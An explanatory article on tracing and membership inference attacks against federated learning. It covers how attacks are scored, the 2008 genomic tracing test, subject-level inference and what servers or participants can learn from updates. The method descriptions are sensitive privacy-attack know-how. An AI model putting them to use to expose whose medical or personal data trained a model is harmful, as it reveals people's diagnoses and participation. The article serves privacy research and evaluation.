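# Tracing attacks that reveal whose data trained a federated model

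## How federated training works and how inference attacks are scored

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data from many clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks, that keep their data to themselves. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name and the standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Their motivating cases were phone keyboards and photo apps.

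The raw data stay where they are, but the changes and the finished model both depend on them. A tracing attack uses this dependence to find out whether any data from a particular person or client went into training. Revealing that fact alone can do harm. For example, if a model was trained on people with HIV, anyone who learns that a patient's records were used also learns the patient's diagnosis. Most methods for scoring tracing attacks come from work on membership inference, a closely related attack that tests whether one particular record was in the training set.

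### One round of training

Training runs in rounds, often hundreds or thousands of them. In federated averaging, the algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, a round goes like this:

1. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the current shared model.
2. Each client trains the model on its own records. It takes a small batch, works out how the loss (a number that measures the model's error) responds to each of the model's parameters, and shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Then it takes the next batch.
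3. Each client returns its new parameters, or the difference from the old ones. This is the client's update.
4. The server averages the returned models, giving more weight to clients with more records. The average is the shared model for the next round.

If client k holds nₖ records and returns the parameters wₖ, and the clients in the round hold n records between them, the new shared model is

w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

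A toy model has a single parameter w, its prediction of how many days a patient will stay in hospital. The loss on a patient who stayed x days is ½(w − x)². The round starts at w = 2. Three clinics each take one training step over all their records with a learning rate of 0.5, which moves w halfway towards the clinic's average stay.

| Clinic | Records | Average stay | Returned model | Update | Weight |
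|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 days | 3.0 | +1.0 | 0.1 |
| B | 30 | 2 days | 2.0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 60 | 1 day | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.6 |

The new shared model is 0.1 × 3.0 + 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.8. An unweighted average would have moved w in the opposite direction, to 2.17. Further rounds bring w towards 1.6, the average over all 100 patients, even though no clinic has shared a patient record.

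In this example, anyone who sees clinic A's update and knows the learning rate can recover A's average stay exactly: 2 + 1.0/0.5 = 4. The same calculation yields only the average over all three clinics if they see just the change in the shared model. Data can rarely be recovered this exactly from larger models, but McMahan and colleagues pointed out that if a model's inputs are simple word counts and the client sends the total gradient (the direction and size of the parameter change), the non-zero entries reveal exactly which words the user typed.

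Three settings control how much work goes into a round: the fraction of clients that take part, the number of passes each makes over its data, and the batch size. If each client makes one pass with all its data in a single batch, as in the toy example, the method reduces to a simpler one called FedSGD. Doing more local work in each round reduces the number of rounds needed. On a next-word prediction task with over 500,000 clients, FedSGD needed 820 rounds to reach an accuracy that federated averaging reached in 35. Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) note in *The Federation Strikes Back* that when clients do more local work, the server sees only the start and end of each client's local training.

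### Phones and hospitals

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides federated training into two types: cross-device, on very many phones or similar devices, and cross-silo, among a few organisations.

| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | Phones and other personal devices | Hospitals, banks, other organisations |
| Number of clients | Up to 10 billion | Typically 2 to 100 |
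| Clients in one round | 50 to 5,000 | Often 5 to 10 |
| How often a client takes part | Perhaps once in the whole training run | Possibly every round |
| People behind one client | Usually one | Many |

The last row matters most for tracing. Showing that a phone took part effectively shows that its owner did. A hospital's participation may be public knowledge, and the sensitive fact is whether one of its thousands of patients was in the data. A second hospital in the same federation may also hold that patient's records.

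The figures in the table date mostly from 2019. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives newer ones for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard. A Japanese language model was trained for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 devices in each round. About 8.5 million of the 35.5 million devices that were available at some point contributed, each taking part a little over twice on average.

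Those numbers describe the system that Google is now replacing. In the new system, phones upload encrypted training data instead of updates, and training runs inside secure server hardware that shields the data from the operator. Google already trains Gboard models this way. The usual description of federated learning, in which raw data never leave the device, no longer applies to these models, and an attacker has no updates from individual phones to inspect. Nearly all published attacks still assume the classic design. Daly and colleagues cite current cross-silo projects on hospitals' medical records and on fraud detection among banks.

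Client data are also uneven, because one person types far more than another and in a different style. Some research datasets preserve these differences. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) lists FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer, and a Shakespeare dataset divided by speaking role. Others, such as the CIFAR-10 photographs, have no natural owners, so experimenters assign the images to simulated clients. Assigning them at random removes any personal style, which is one of the things a tracing attack could detect, so the choice of dataset affects what an experiment can show about tracing.

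### Telling members from non-members by their loss

Training usually lowers a model's loss more on the training records than on new ones. A record with unusually low loss is therefore somewhat more likely to be a member of the training set. The simplest attack classifies a record as a member if its loss falls below a chosen threshold.

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, formalise this as an experiment in which a coin flip decides whether the attacker receives a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population, and the attacker has to guess which. They define the attacker's advantage as the rate of "member" answers on true members minus the rate on non-members, so it is zero for random guessing and one for an attacker who is always right. They prove that if an attacker answers "non-member" with a probability proportional to the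 model's loss on the record, the advantage equals the model's average loss on new records minus its average loss on training records, divided by the largest possible loss. If the loss just counts mistakes, this is the gap between training and test accuracy.

A classifier that gets every training record right and 92% of new ones would thus give an attacker an advantage of about 0.08, or 54% correct guesses. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained a network on half of CIFAR-10, with 92% test accuracy and an accuracy gap of 8 percentage points. An attack that applied a threshold to the network's loss, which reflects its confidence as well as its mistakes, guessed correctly 60% of the time.

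Overfitting, the technical name for a large gap of this kind, is sufficient for membership inference to work but not strictly necessary. Yeom and colleagues also show that a maliciously altered training algorithm can produce a model that generalises almost as well as before and still reveals membership to someone with the right key. In ordinary training, though, the gap is a good guide to the risk, and small datasets with many features are the worst case. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes a four-client test on soybean genomes, part of a 2025 exercise by the US standards agency NIST. The attacker had at most 95 candidate records per client, each with 125,767 gene variants, and de Carvalho Bertoli expects models trained on data of that shape to overfit severely.

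All of this applies to a federated model. In their survey, *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out that an attacker who takes part in training can also follow the loss on a record from round to round.

### The measures

Suppose an attack faces 100 members and 100 non-members. It answers "member" for 60 of the members and, wrongly, for 40 of the non-members.

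- The **true positive rate** is the share of members that the attack catches: 60/100 = 0.60. **Recall** is another name for it.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags: 40/100 = 0.40.
- **Precision** is the share of its "member" answers that are right: 60/(60 + 40) = 0.60.
- **F1** combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean. In counts it is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP stands for true positives, FP for false positives and FN for missed members. Here it is 120/(120 + 40 + 40) = 0.60.

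All four depend on the threshold. A stricter one flags fewer people of both kinds. The **AUC** removes the choice by covering every threshold at once. It is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, with 0.5 for guessing. If three members score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three non-members score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the member comes out ahead in seven of the nine possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.78. (The name stands for "area under the curve", the curve being a plot of true positive rate against false positive rate.)

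An attack can get a high F1 without using the model at all. On the same 200 records, an attack that always answers "member" catches all 100 members and wrongly flags all 100 non-members, so its F1 is 200/(200 + 100 + 0) = 0.67. That beats the 0.60 of the attack above, even though that attack had learned something. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that a classifier with no information gets its best expected F1 by calling everything positive. If a fraction b of the test records are members, that score is 2b/(1 + b), which is 0.67 at b = 0.5 and 0.95 at b = 0.9. An F1 near 0.67 on a balanced test set is therefore no evidence that an attack works, and an F1 can't be interpreted without the share of members.

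### Why false positives matter most

Accuracy and AUC are averages, so they can obscure whether an attack is useless or dangerous. Carlini and colleagues looked at the 1% of CIFAR-10 images with the lowest loss, where the loss attack's predictions of membership should be most reliable. Those predictions were right 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Among the 1% with the highest loss, every image was a non-member, as the attack predicted. The attack's 60% accuracy came from identifying non-members. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified no members. Some images are easy, so the model has low loss on them whether or not they were in the training set.

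They also describe two hypothetical attacks with the same average accuracy. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses on the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time on everybody. Only the first exposes anyone. They therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, a practice now widely adopted.

The case for it gets stronger outside the laboratory, where members are usually rare. If p is the attacker's prior probability that the target is a member, precision becomes

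p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The table applies the formula to three invented attacks.

| True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision, p = 50% | Precision, p = 10% | Precision, p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 98% | 85% | 34% |
| 5% | 0.01% | 99.8% | 98% | 83% |

The first attack catches twelve times as many members as the others, and an accusation based on it would usually be false.

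Researchers dispute how often real attacks meet a strict standard. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) require 95% precision when 10% of the tested records are members (p = 10%), which means a true positive rate at least 171 times the false positive rate. They also require that the model be competitive and not overfitted, and that the attack be practical to run. They conclude that membership inference is a weak threat under these conditions. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) supports this conclusion. It re-tests the strong attack built by Carlini and colleagues, which trains many models to learn how the loss on each record behaves with and without that record in training. Precision was perfect when the testers tuned the threshold on the target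 model itself. It fell when they set the threshold using the attacker's own models, as a real attacker would have to, and was between 25% and 50% in the weakest cases.

An attack's precision depends heavily on p, the prior probability that a person was in the training data. Someone who already has good reason to suspect that a patient was in a study may start from p = 50%, and then a true-positive rate 19 times the false-positive rate is enough for 95% precision. Carlini and colleagues would count an attack as successful if it reliably exposed even a few people in a sensitive dataset, however many it missed.

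Recent federated work does report the stricter measure. *United We Defend* (2026), for example, gives both AUC and the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate for ten clients. Small experiments cannot measure performance at that rate, because with fewer than 1,000 non-members a single false positive pushes the rate above 0.1%. The blind test set in the NIST soybean exercise had only 73 records.

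Even a large test may reveal little about the risk of falsely accusing a particular person. Researchers usually pool the scores of many people and set one threshold for all of them. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the resulting false positive rate is not calibrated for each individual. A pooled rate of 0.1% could mean that everyone has a 0.1% chance of being falsely accused, or that 99 people in 100 have no chance and the remaining person has a 10% chance.

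## How tracing a person differs from testing a single record

Membership inference tests whether one record was in the training data, but someone who wants to expose a patient usually wants to know whether any of the patient's records were. A negative result for one record doesn't settle that, because the hospital may have used another. The attacker may also have none of the hospital's records. *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suri, Kanani and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of face recognition, where an attacker can easily get some photographs of the target, but probably not the ones in the training set.

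Attacks on this broader question are older than federated learning, and so is the word "tracing", which researchers now use in several incompatible ways.

### The genomic test of 2008

*Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, defines tracing as using statistics about a dataset to determine whether it contains a specific person's data. The name comes from traitor tracing, the cryptographic problem of working out which customer leaked a decryption key. The best-known tracing attack is from genetics, where *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, by Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), showed that anyone with a person's DNA profile could tell whether that person was in a study, even if the study had published only averages.

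Researchers who study the genetics of disease examine hundreds of thousands of SNPs, places in the genome where people commonly differ by a single letter. A typical SNP has two variants, A and B, and everyone carries two copies of it, so a person's share of A is 0, 0.5 or 1. In many studies, researchers published the average share of A among their patients at each SNP, partly because they believed that averaging over many people would hide each individual.

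The attacker needs the target's profile, the study's averages, and the averages for a reference population of similar ancestry. The test then goes like this:

1. At SNP j, measure the distance between the target's share Yⱼ and the reference average Popⱼ.
2. Measure the distance between Yⱼ and the study's average Mⱼ.
3. Subtract the second distance from the first: Dⱼ = |Yⱼ − Popⱼ| − |Yⱼ − Mⱼ|. The result is positive if the target is closer to the study than to the reference population.
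4. Average D over all s SNPs and divide by the standard error: T = mean(D) / (SD(D)/√s).
5. If T is far above zero, conclude that the target was in the study.

For someone outside the study, the values of D scatter around zero. A participant's own DNA has pulled every average slightly towards them, so their values of D are slightly positive on average.

One participant barely changes the study's average at any single SNP, so each SNP gives very weak evidence of membership. Suppose 40% of the copies in the reference population are A, the study's 1,000 patients have an average of 0.41, and the target has two copies of A. Then D = 0.60 − 0.59 = 0.01. Chance alone moves an average over 1,000 people by about 0.011, while the target's own data, if included, would move it by only 0.6/1,000 = 0.0006. Over all the profiles a participant could have at such a SNP, the mean of D is about 0.0003, or 0.026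 standard deviations. But with 50,000 independent SNPs of this kind, a participant's T comes to about 0.026 × √50,000 = 5.9. An outsider would score that high by chance less than once in a hundred million tries.

Homer and colleagues tested the method on physical mixtures of DNA from known people. In the mixtures with more than 40 contributors, it identified every contributor, including those who had supplied well under 1% of the DNA, with no false positives. Using 50,000 SNPs worked as well as using all 504,605. The only false positives came in two-person mixtures, where close relatives of the contributors scored about midway between contributors and strangers.

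The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, responded by restricting access to such averages in the studies they fund. *Scalable Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing Methodology for Genome-Wide Association Studies* (Yu, Fienberg and colleagues, 2014) reports that the American restrictions were still in force six years later. It also reports that Braun and colleagues thought the test's assumptions too strict for real studies. Neighbouring SNPs tend to be inherited together, so 50,000 of them carry less information than 50,000 independent ones. And if the study and the reference population differ in ancestry, an outsider's values of D may all be slightly biased in the same direction, and the test adds up that bias just as it would a real contribution.

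Publishing inexact averages does not reliably prevent tracing. *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts* (Dwork, Smith and colleagues, 2015) describes a test that works on heavily distorted averages and needs only one person for reference. It codes each attribute as +1 or −1, multiplies the target's values by the published averages and adds up the products. If the total exceeds the reference person's total by a set margin, the test classifies the target as a member. Because it assumes so little, the test needs on the order of n² attributes for a dataset of n people, and it is only guaranteed to identify at least one of them. With exact averages and a large reference group, on the order of n attributes are enough. *The Price of Selection in Differential Privacy* (Bafna and Ullman, 2017) proves that a list of the most common attributes, without any numbers, can be enough to trace people when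 the data are random and the list is long enough.

In *Quantifying the Privacy Risks of Learning High-Dimensional Graphical Models*, Murakonda, Shokri and Theodorakopoulos (2019) connect this work to machine learning. For m independent averages over n people, the best possible test separates members from non-members by √(m/n) standard deviations. That is 7.1 in the example above, so the 2008 test achieves most of the possible separation. Murakonda et al. show that about the same formula holds for Bayesian networks, a family of statistical models, if m is the number of independent parameters. A model with more parameters or fewer training records therefore exposes its training data more. The result does not cover deep neural networks.

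### Four questions about one hospital model

Murakonda and colleagues use "tracing" and "membership inference" interchangeably, as do Kamath and Ullman (2020) in *A Primer on Private Statistics*. This is harmless in their setting because each person is one row of the dataset. But in federated learning, a person can have many records spread over several clients.

Suppose that hospitals A, B and C train a model together, while hospital D declines to join. Maria was a patient at A in 2021 and 2023, and at B in 2024. Hospital A trains on her 2021 record but keeps the 2023 one for testing. Hospital B trains on her 2024 record. She has never been to C. An attacker could ask four different questions:

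| Question | Answer | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Did training use this record? | 2021 record: yes; 2023 record: no | Membership inference |
| Did training use any of Maria's data? | Yes | Tracing a subject |
| Did this hospital take part? | A, B and C: yes; D: no | Tracing a client |
| Which hospital holds this training record? | 2021 record: A; 2024 record: B | Source inference |

A positive result for any one of Maria's records shows that she is in the data, but a negative result for her 2023 record leaves open whether her other records were used. The attacker learns nothing about her from the fact that C took part. In source inference, the attacker already knows that a record is in the training data and tries to find out where it came from. The source can be the most sensitive fact, for instance if B is an addiction clinic.

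Fan, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Privacy Preserving Deep Learning*, use "tracing" for the fourth question. Their attacker reconstructs training data from the gradients that participants share, compares a given item with the reconstructions, and identifies the participant it belongs to. Their "membership attack" recovers the class label of a training item, such as which digit an image shows. Some recent papers avoid this confusion by naming the target. *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) defines record-level and user-level membership inference separately, and *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) sorts attacks on language models by whether they target a sample, a user, a dataset or an entity. From here on, "tracing" refers to the second and third questions.

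Some of the questions are equivalent in simple cases. If every person has exactly one record, testing the record is the same as tracing the person, so Suri and colleagues treat record-level privacy as a special case of subject-level privacy. If every client is a phone with one owner, tracing the client amounts to tracing the person, though this no longer holds if people share a tablet or own a second phone. If each phone with one owner also holds just one record, the first three questions all have the same answer, and the fourth is trivial for anyone who knows whose record it is.

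When the clients are hospitals or shops, the risk to a client can differ widely from the risk to the people in its data. Suri and colleagues imagine shoppers with very different habits who each divide their purchases evenly among several retailers. The retailers' datasets then look alike even though the shoppers differ. Similar shoppers, unevenly distributed, can also produce retailers with very different data. So an experiment that treats each retailer as the target reveals little about how exposed the shoppers are.

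### A formal definition

Let S₀ be a set of people and s a target who is not one of them, and let S₁ be the same set with s added. Each person has a data distribution, which describes the handwriting, purchases or scans that the person tends to produce. In the definition of Suri and colleagues, D₀ combines the distributions of everyone in S₀, and D₁ those of everyone in S₁:

D_b = ⋃ Dˢ over all subjects s in S_b, where b is 0 or 1

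The attacker has to tell whether a model was trained on data from D₀ or D₁. How the records are divided among the clients doesn't matter. The right answer is "yes" whether one hospital has all of Maria's records or every hospital has a few.

This definition compares two possible models for the same target. Training such a pair for every target would take a lot of computation, so experiments usually train one model and compare different people. *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* formalises this version as a game in which the experimenter picks some users at random, trains a model on their data, and flips a coin to decide whether the attacker gets a user from the training group or from the rest. Suri and colleagues tested their attacks in a similar way on the FEMNIST handwriting images. They trained on 1,750 of the roughly 3,500 writers and kept the other 1,750 as non-members.

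A one-model experiment and the formal definition can disagree about individuals. In the experiment, a simple attack will tend to label a writer with very regular handwriting a member whether or not the model trained on their data, just as a loss threshold misjudges easy images. The formal definition concerns how much the model would change if that person's data were removed. Because random assignment makes members and non-members alike on average, the experiment's AUC is a fair summary of the whole population, but not of any one person. For individuals, a reference model trained without the target's data helps by showing how predictable that data is to begin with.

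### Training records and fresh samples

*User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two attacks by the data the attacker has. In user-level membership inference, the attacker has the actual records that training may have used, while in user inference the attacker has only fresh samples from the same person, which were not in the training data. The second attack is often more realistic. If a company trains a model on its employees' email, anyone who has corresponded with an employee has some of that person's messages, though not necessarily the ones the company used.

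In the 2008 genomic test, tracing a person was the same as testing a single record, because a new DNA sample gives the same profile as the old one. A new email or scan differs from the person's earlier ones, so it can help show whether their data trained the model only if the model has learned something that the person's data have in common.

Language models do learn users' habits. Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) them on Reddit comments, news articles and emails from the company Enron, using centralized rather than federated training. They tracked the loss on documents that were not in the training data. This loss kept falling for people whose other documents were in the training data, but began to rise for everyone else. The model was overfitting to the training users' habits as well as to their documents.

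Suri and colleagues measured how much less accurate an attack is when the attacker has only fresh samples. They trained a handwriting model on half of each member's images, then ran their attack once with those images and once with the other half. In ordinary centralised training, the attack reached an F1 of at least 0.85 with the fresh images, compared with about 0.67 for calling everyone a member. It scored somewhat higher with the training images, but this gap was smaller under federated training. These 2022 results come from a small image model with 16 simulated clients. Handwriting also favours the attacker, because a person's style carries over from one image to the next.

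A positive result is harder to interpret when the attacker uses fresh samples, because it shows only that the model was trained on data similar to the target's, which may have come from someone else. Relatives caused this problem in the genomic experiments. Kandpal and colleagues' method works only if two samples from one person are, on average, more alike than samples from different people.

In their survey, Dwork and colleagues do not count it as a privacy breach when a dataset shows that smoking causes cancer. This reveals something about every smoker, but the same conclusion would follow if any particular smoker's data had been left out. Similarly, a model trained on the letters of Maria's sister may do unusually well on Maria's letters even if Maria took no part. An attacker who then concludes that she did is mistaken. An experiment can catch such mistakes only if some of its non-members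 closely resemble members.

### How weak signals add up

An attacker who traces a person can benefit from combining evidence across many of that person's records, whereas membership inference tests only one.

Suppose the attacker gives each item a score, which is higher if the model seems to have learned from the person who produced it. The scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 for people who were not in the training data and δ for people who were. The attacker averages the scores of m items from each person.

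If the scores are independent, each person's average has variance 1/m. The difference between a random member's average and a random non-member's is then normal, with mean δ and variance 1/m + 1/m = 2/m. The AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

AUC = Φ(δ / √(2/m)) = Φ(δ · √(m/2))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. With δ = 0.2, one item gives Φ(0.14) = 0.56, which is barely better than guessing. Averaging 25 items gives 0.76, and averaging 100 gives 0.92. The signal grows with the square root of the number of items, as it does with the number of SNPs in the genomic test.

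Scores from the same person are rarely independent. If any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of the average contains m variances of 1 and m(m − 1) covariances of ρ, all divided by m²:

[m + m(m − 1)ρ] / m² = [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

Putting this in place of 1/m gives the general formula:

AUC = Φ(δ · √(m / (2[1 + (m − 1)ρ])))

| Items per person | AUC, ρ = 0 | AUC, ρ = 0.01 | AUC, ρ = 0.1 |
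|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 25 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | above 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

Even a small correlation between items removes most of the benefit of having many. If the correlation is ρ, m items give as much evidence as m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent ones. At ρ = 0.1, a hundred items give as much evidence as about nine independent ones, and no number of items gives more than ten would.

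The difference is even larger at the strict thresholds that matter for accusing someone. If the attacker allows one false positive per 1,000 non-members, testing 100 independent items identifies 14% of members. Testing 100 items with a correlation of 0.1 identifies 0.7%, and testing a single item identifies 0.2%.

The losses on one person's documents are correlated because people differ in ways that have nothing to do with membership. If someone writes plain, predictable prose, the model will have a low loss on everything they write. Averaging over more of their documents cancels out the quirks of individual documents, but it can't remove the effect of a trait they all share. Comparing the losses with those of a reference model can remove part of that effect.

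Similarity between a person's documents can also help the attacker. If the documents share a signature or a favorite phrase, training on some of them makes the model better at predicting the others, which raises δ. Kandpal and colleagues find that people with highly similar documents are easier to trace. In the formula, ρ measures only how much the scores vary together among people with the same membership status.

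Their results also show how far a real attack can fall short of the independent case. On a collection of news articles, with each website counted as a user, the AUC was 0.62 with one document and 0.68 with 50. An AUC of 0.62 from one document corresponds to δ = 0.43, and 50 independent documents with that shift would give 0.98. The observed 0.68 fits a correlation of about 0.4, even though the attack already used a reference model. This estimate is rough because the one-document result is uncertain enough that anything from about 0.2 to 0.7 would fit, and because the formula treats every website as equally exposed, although some had far more articles in the training data than others. At a correlation of 0.4, the AUC would stay close to 0.68 however many more documents the attacker collected.

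## Who the attacker is and what each party can see

An attacker trying to learn whether a particular patient's records helped train a model shared by several hospitals might be a customer who can only query the model, an employee of a participating hospital, or the operator of the server that coordinates training. They can see very different amounts of the training process, and some can interfere with it.

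### Six attackers

The last column of the table shows which of the four questions about the hospital model the attacker has evidence on. "Record" stands for membership inference, "person" and "client" for the two kinds of tracing, and "source" for source inference. An entry does not mean that an attack will succeed.

| Attacker | Sees | Can change | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Predictions of the finished model, or its parameters if they are public | Nothing | Record, person |
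| Participant | The shared model in each round it joins, plus its own data and update | Nothing | Record, person; rarely client or source |
| Active participant | The same | Its own updates | The same, more accurately |
| Honest-but-curious server | Every client's update and which clients sent one | Nothing | All four |
| Active server | The same | The model each client receives | All four, more accurately |
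| Eavesdropper | Who exchanges data with the server and when; the updates too if they are unencrypted | Nothing | Client; all four if the updates are readable |

An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but analyses everything it receives. It already has the list of participating clients because it picked them. Its main advantage over a participant is that it can examine each client's update separately, unless the clients use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. An active server can also send a client a model designed to expose that client's data.

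The participant's main advantage over an outsider is seeing many versions of the model. Chang, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Privacy Auditing in Federated Learning*, measured how quickly a model's confidence on a record rises from round to round, because it rises faster for training records. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, this method identified 54.4% of training records at a false positive rate of 1%. None of the methods they compared it with identified more than 15.2%.

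How much a participant sees depends on the type of federation. Anyone with the right app can join a phone federation, but a phone may take part only once or twice, alongside thousands of others. A hospital may take part in every round, with fewer than ten others. It also knows who they are, and it probably has a contract with them that an attack would violate.

### What the attacker already knows

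Every attack also needs some background knowledge. To trace a person, the attacker needs samples of that person's data. These are easy to get for phone users, because everyone they write to has some of their messages. Medical scans are much harder to get, but another hospital that treated the same patient has some, and it may be in the federation.

The attacker also needs a threshold for calling someone a member, and can set one using a few people whose membership is already known. Suri and colleagues reached an F1 of up to 0.8 with as few as five such people, compared with 0.67 for calling everyone a member. But five people are far too few to set a threshold that keeps false positives rare. A participating hospital can use the many patients whose records it trained on or held back for testing, while a phone owner has only themselves and perhaps some friends.

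Many attacks require **data for shadow models**, which the attacker trains to imitate the attacked model. Because the attacker chose the shadow models' training data, they can observe how these models treat members and non-members. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2019) compared attackers with different kinds of knowledge on a centrally trained CIFAR-100 model. An attacker who knew half of the training set classified the remaining records with 74.3% accuracy, while one who used a shadow model reached 64.2%. A third attacker had a pool of records that included some members, but didn't know which, and reached 71.2% by sorting the records into two groups based on the model's responses.

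An attacker can easily find text for imitating a keyboard model, but medical data are harder to get. Even a participating hospital has data only on its own patients, who may differ from those elsewhere. Chang and colleagues say federated participants often face this obstacle. They partly overcame it by training their reference models to behave like the shared model, which raised the share of members identified on CIFAR-100 from 54.4% to 62.6%.

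A participating hospital knows the **training settings**, such as the model's architecture, the learning rate and the number of local passes, because it runs the training. The same settings are in the software on every participating phone, but extracting them takes skill. An outsider depends on what the developers publish.

A curious hospital is therefore much better equipped to attack than a curious phone owner. Most experiments with participants as attackers involve between two and thirty clients, so they also fit hospitals better than phones.

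### Participants who only watch

A participant can subtract its own contribution from the change in the shared model to get everyone else's combined update. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) showed what this combined update can reveal.

One attack tests whether a particular record was in a training batch. A model that takes words or places as input has a separate row of parameters for each one, and a training step changes only the rows for items in the current batch. With places as input, the changed rows therefore identify every place in the batch. If these include all the places in the target's record, the attacker concludes that the record was in the batch.

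Melis and colleagues tested this with two parties who trained a model to predict people's gender from their Foursquare check-ins. The attack found every member. With 100 records in a batch, 99% of the people it identified as members were members, but with 2,000 only 62% were, because a long list of places includes many non-members' places by coincidence. The method also needs an update after every batch, whereas in federated averaging the list would cover all of a client's data.

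Their experiment with faces is closer to tracing a person. The shared model predicts gender from a photograph, and the attacker wants to know whether a particular person appears in another participant's photographs. The attacker has different photographs of the same person, as well as photographs of other people. The attack goes like this:

1. Take the current shared model and compute the gradients for batches that include the target and for batches that don't.
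2. Repeat this over many rounds, and train a classifier to tell the two kinds of gradient apart.
3. Apply the classifier to the other participants' combined update.

With two parties, the AUC was above 0.8 for three of the five people tested when the target was in half of the photographs in a batch. A similar attack on a model trained on Yelp reviews recognised authors with an AUC above 0.95, even when the target had written only 30% of the reviews in a batch. Neither model's task had anything to do with identity, but Melis and colleagues found that the lower layers had learned to separate inputs by features irrelevant to the task.

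Federated averaging made the attack less reliable. In tests with three and five participants, 80% of one participant's photographs showed the target, and the attacker had as many photographs of that person. The attack clearly detected two of the faces and failed on two others. Few real clients would have a collection so dominated by one person, although someone who mostly takes selfies might.

The signal also weakens as more participants join. When Melis and colleagues tried to detect features such as sunglasses from updates sent after every batch, the AUC was still around 0.8 with a dozen participants but fell with more. Some review authors remained recognisable among 30 participants, probably because they used unusual combinations of words.

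Nasr and colleagues compared attacks by a participant with attacks by the server in federations of four clients. Each attack tests whether a single record was used in training. The attacker computes the loss and its gradient for that record on five versions of the model from different stages of training, and a neural network combines them into a membership score. The attacker trained this network on thousands of records already known to be in or out of the training data. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

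| Data | Participant, watching | Participant, interfering | Server, watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs (AlexNet model) | 73.1% | 76.3% | 85.1% |
| Texas hospital records | 62.4% | 66.4% | 66.4% |
| Shopping records | 65.8% | 69.8% | 72.4% |

The experiment on photographs makes the participant's attack look stronger than it would usually be. There were too few images for four separate datasets, so the clients' datasets overlapped. They held 120,000 images in total, drawn from a collection of 60,000, and each image was held by at least two clients on average. In the other two experiments, the clients shared no records and the participant did worse. At 62.4% accuracy, with equal error rates for members and non-members, about 84% of accusations would be false if one candidate in ten was a member.

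Accuracy also fell quickly as the federation grew. In a separate test on the photographs, a watching participant was right 89.0% of the time with two clients and 67.2% with five.

### One hospital against another's patients

Brain scans provide a more realistic test. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Deep Regression Models for Neuroimaging* (2021), Gupta, Stripelis and colleagues divided 8,356 scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study, among eight simulated sites. Together the sites trained a model to estimate a person's age from a scan. Each site then attacked the other seven, for a total of 56 attacker-victim pairs.

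Each site could attack the others without inside information about them. It trained its attack on scans of its own patients, which it knew were in the training data, and on scans that no site had used for training. It then applied the attack to the other sites' patients, using the shared models from the last five rounds.

Gupta and colleagues counted an attack as successful if its accuracy was above 50%, and averaged only the successful ones. The last column below averages their results over all 56 pairs. The figures are for one of the two networks they tested, and the other's are similar.

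| Division of the scans | Successful pairs | Accuracy, successful pairs | Accuracy, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers, similar ages | 56 of 56 | 60% | 60% |
| Equal numbers, different ages | 28 of 56 | 61% | about 50% |
| Unequal numbers, different ages | 25 of 56 | 64% | about 49% |

When the sites had patients of different ages, the average attack was no better than guessing, though results for individual pairs of sites ranged from 27% to 83%. This is probably because the attack could use each patient's age. An attack trained at a site with mostly young patients associates youth with membership, so it misclassifies patients at a site with mostly old ones.

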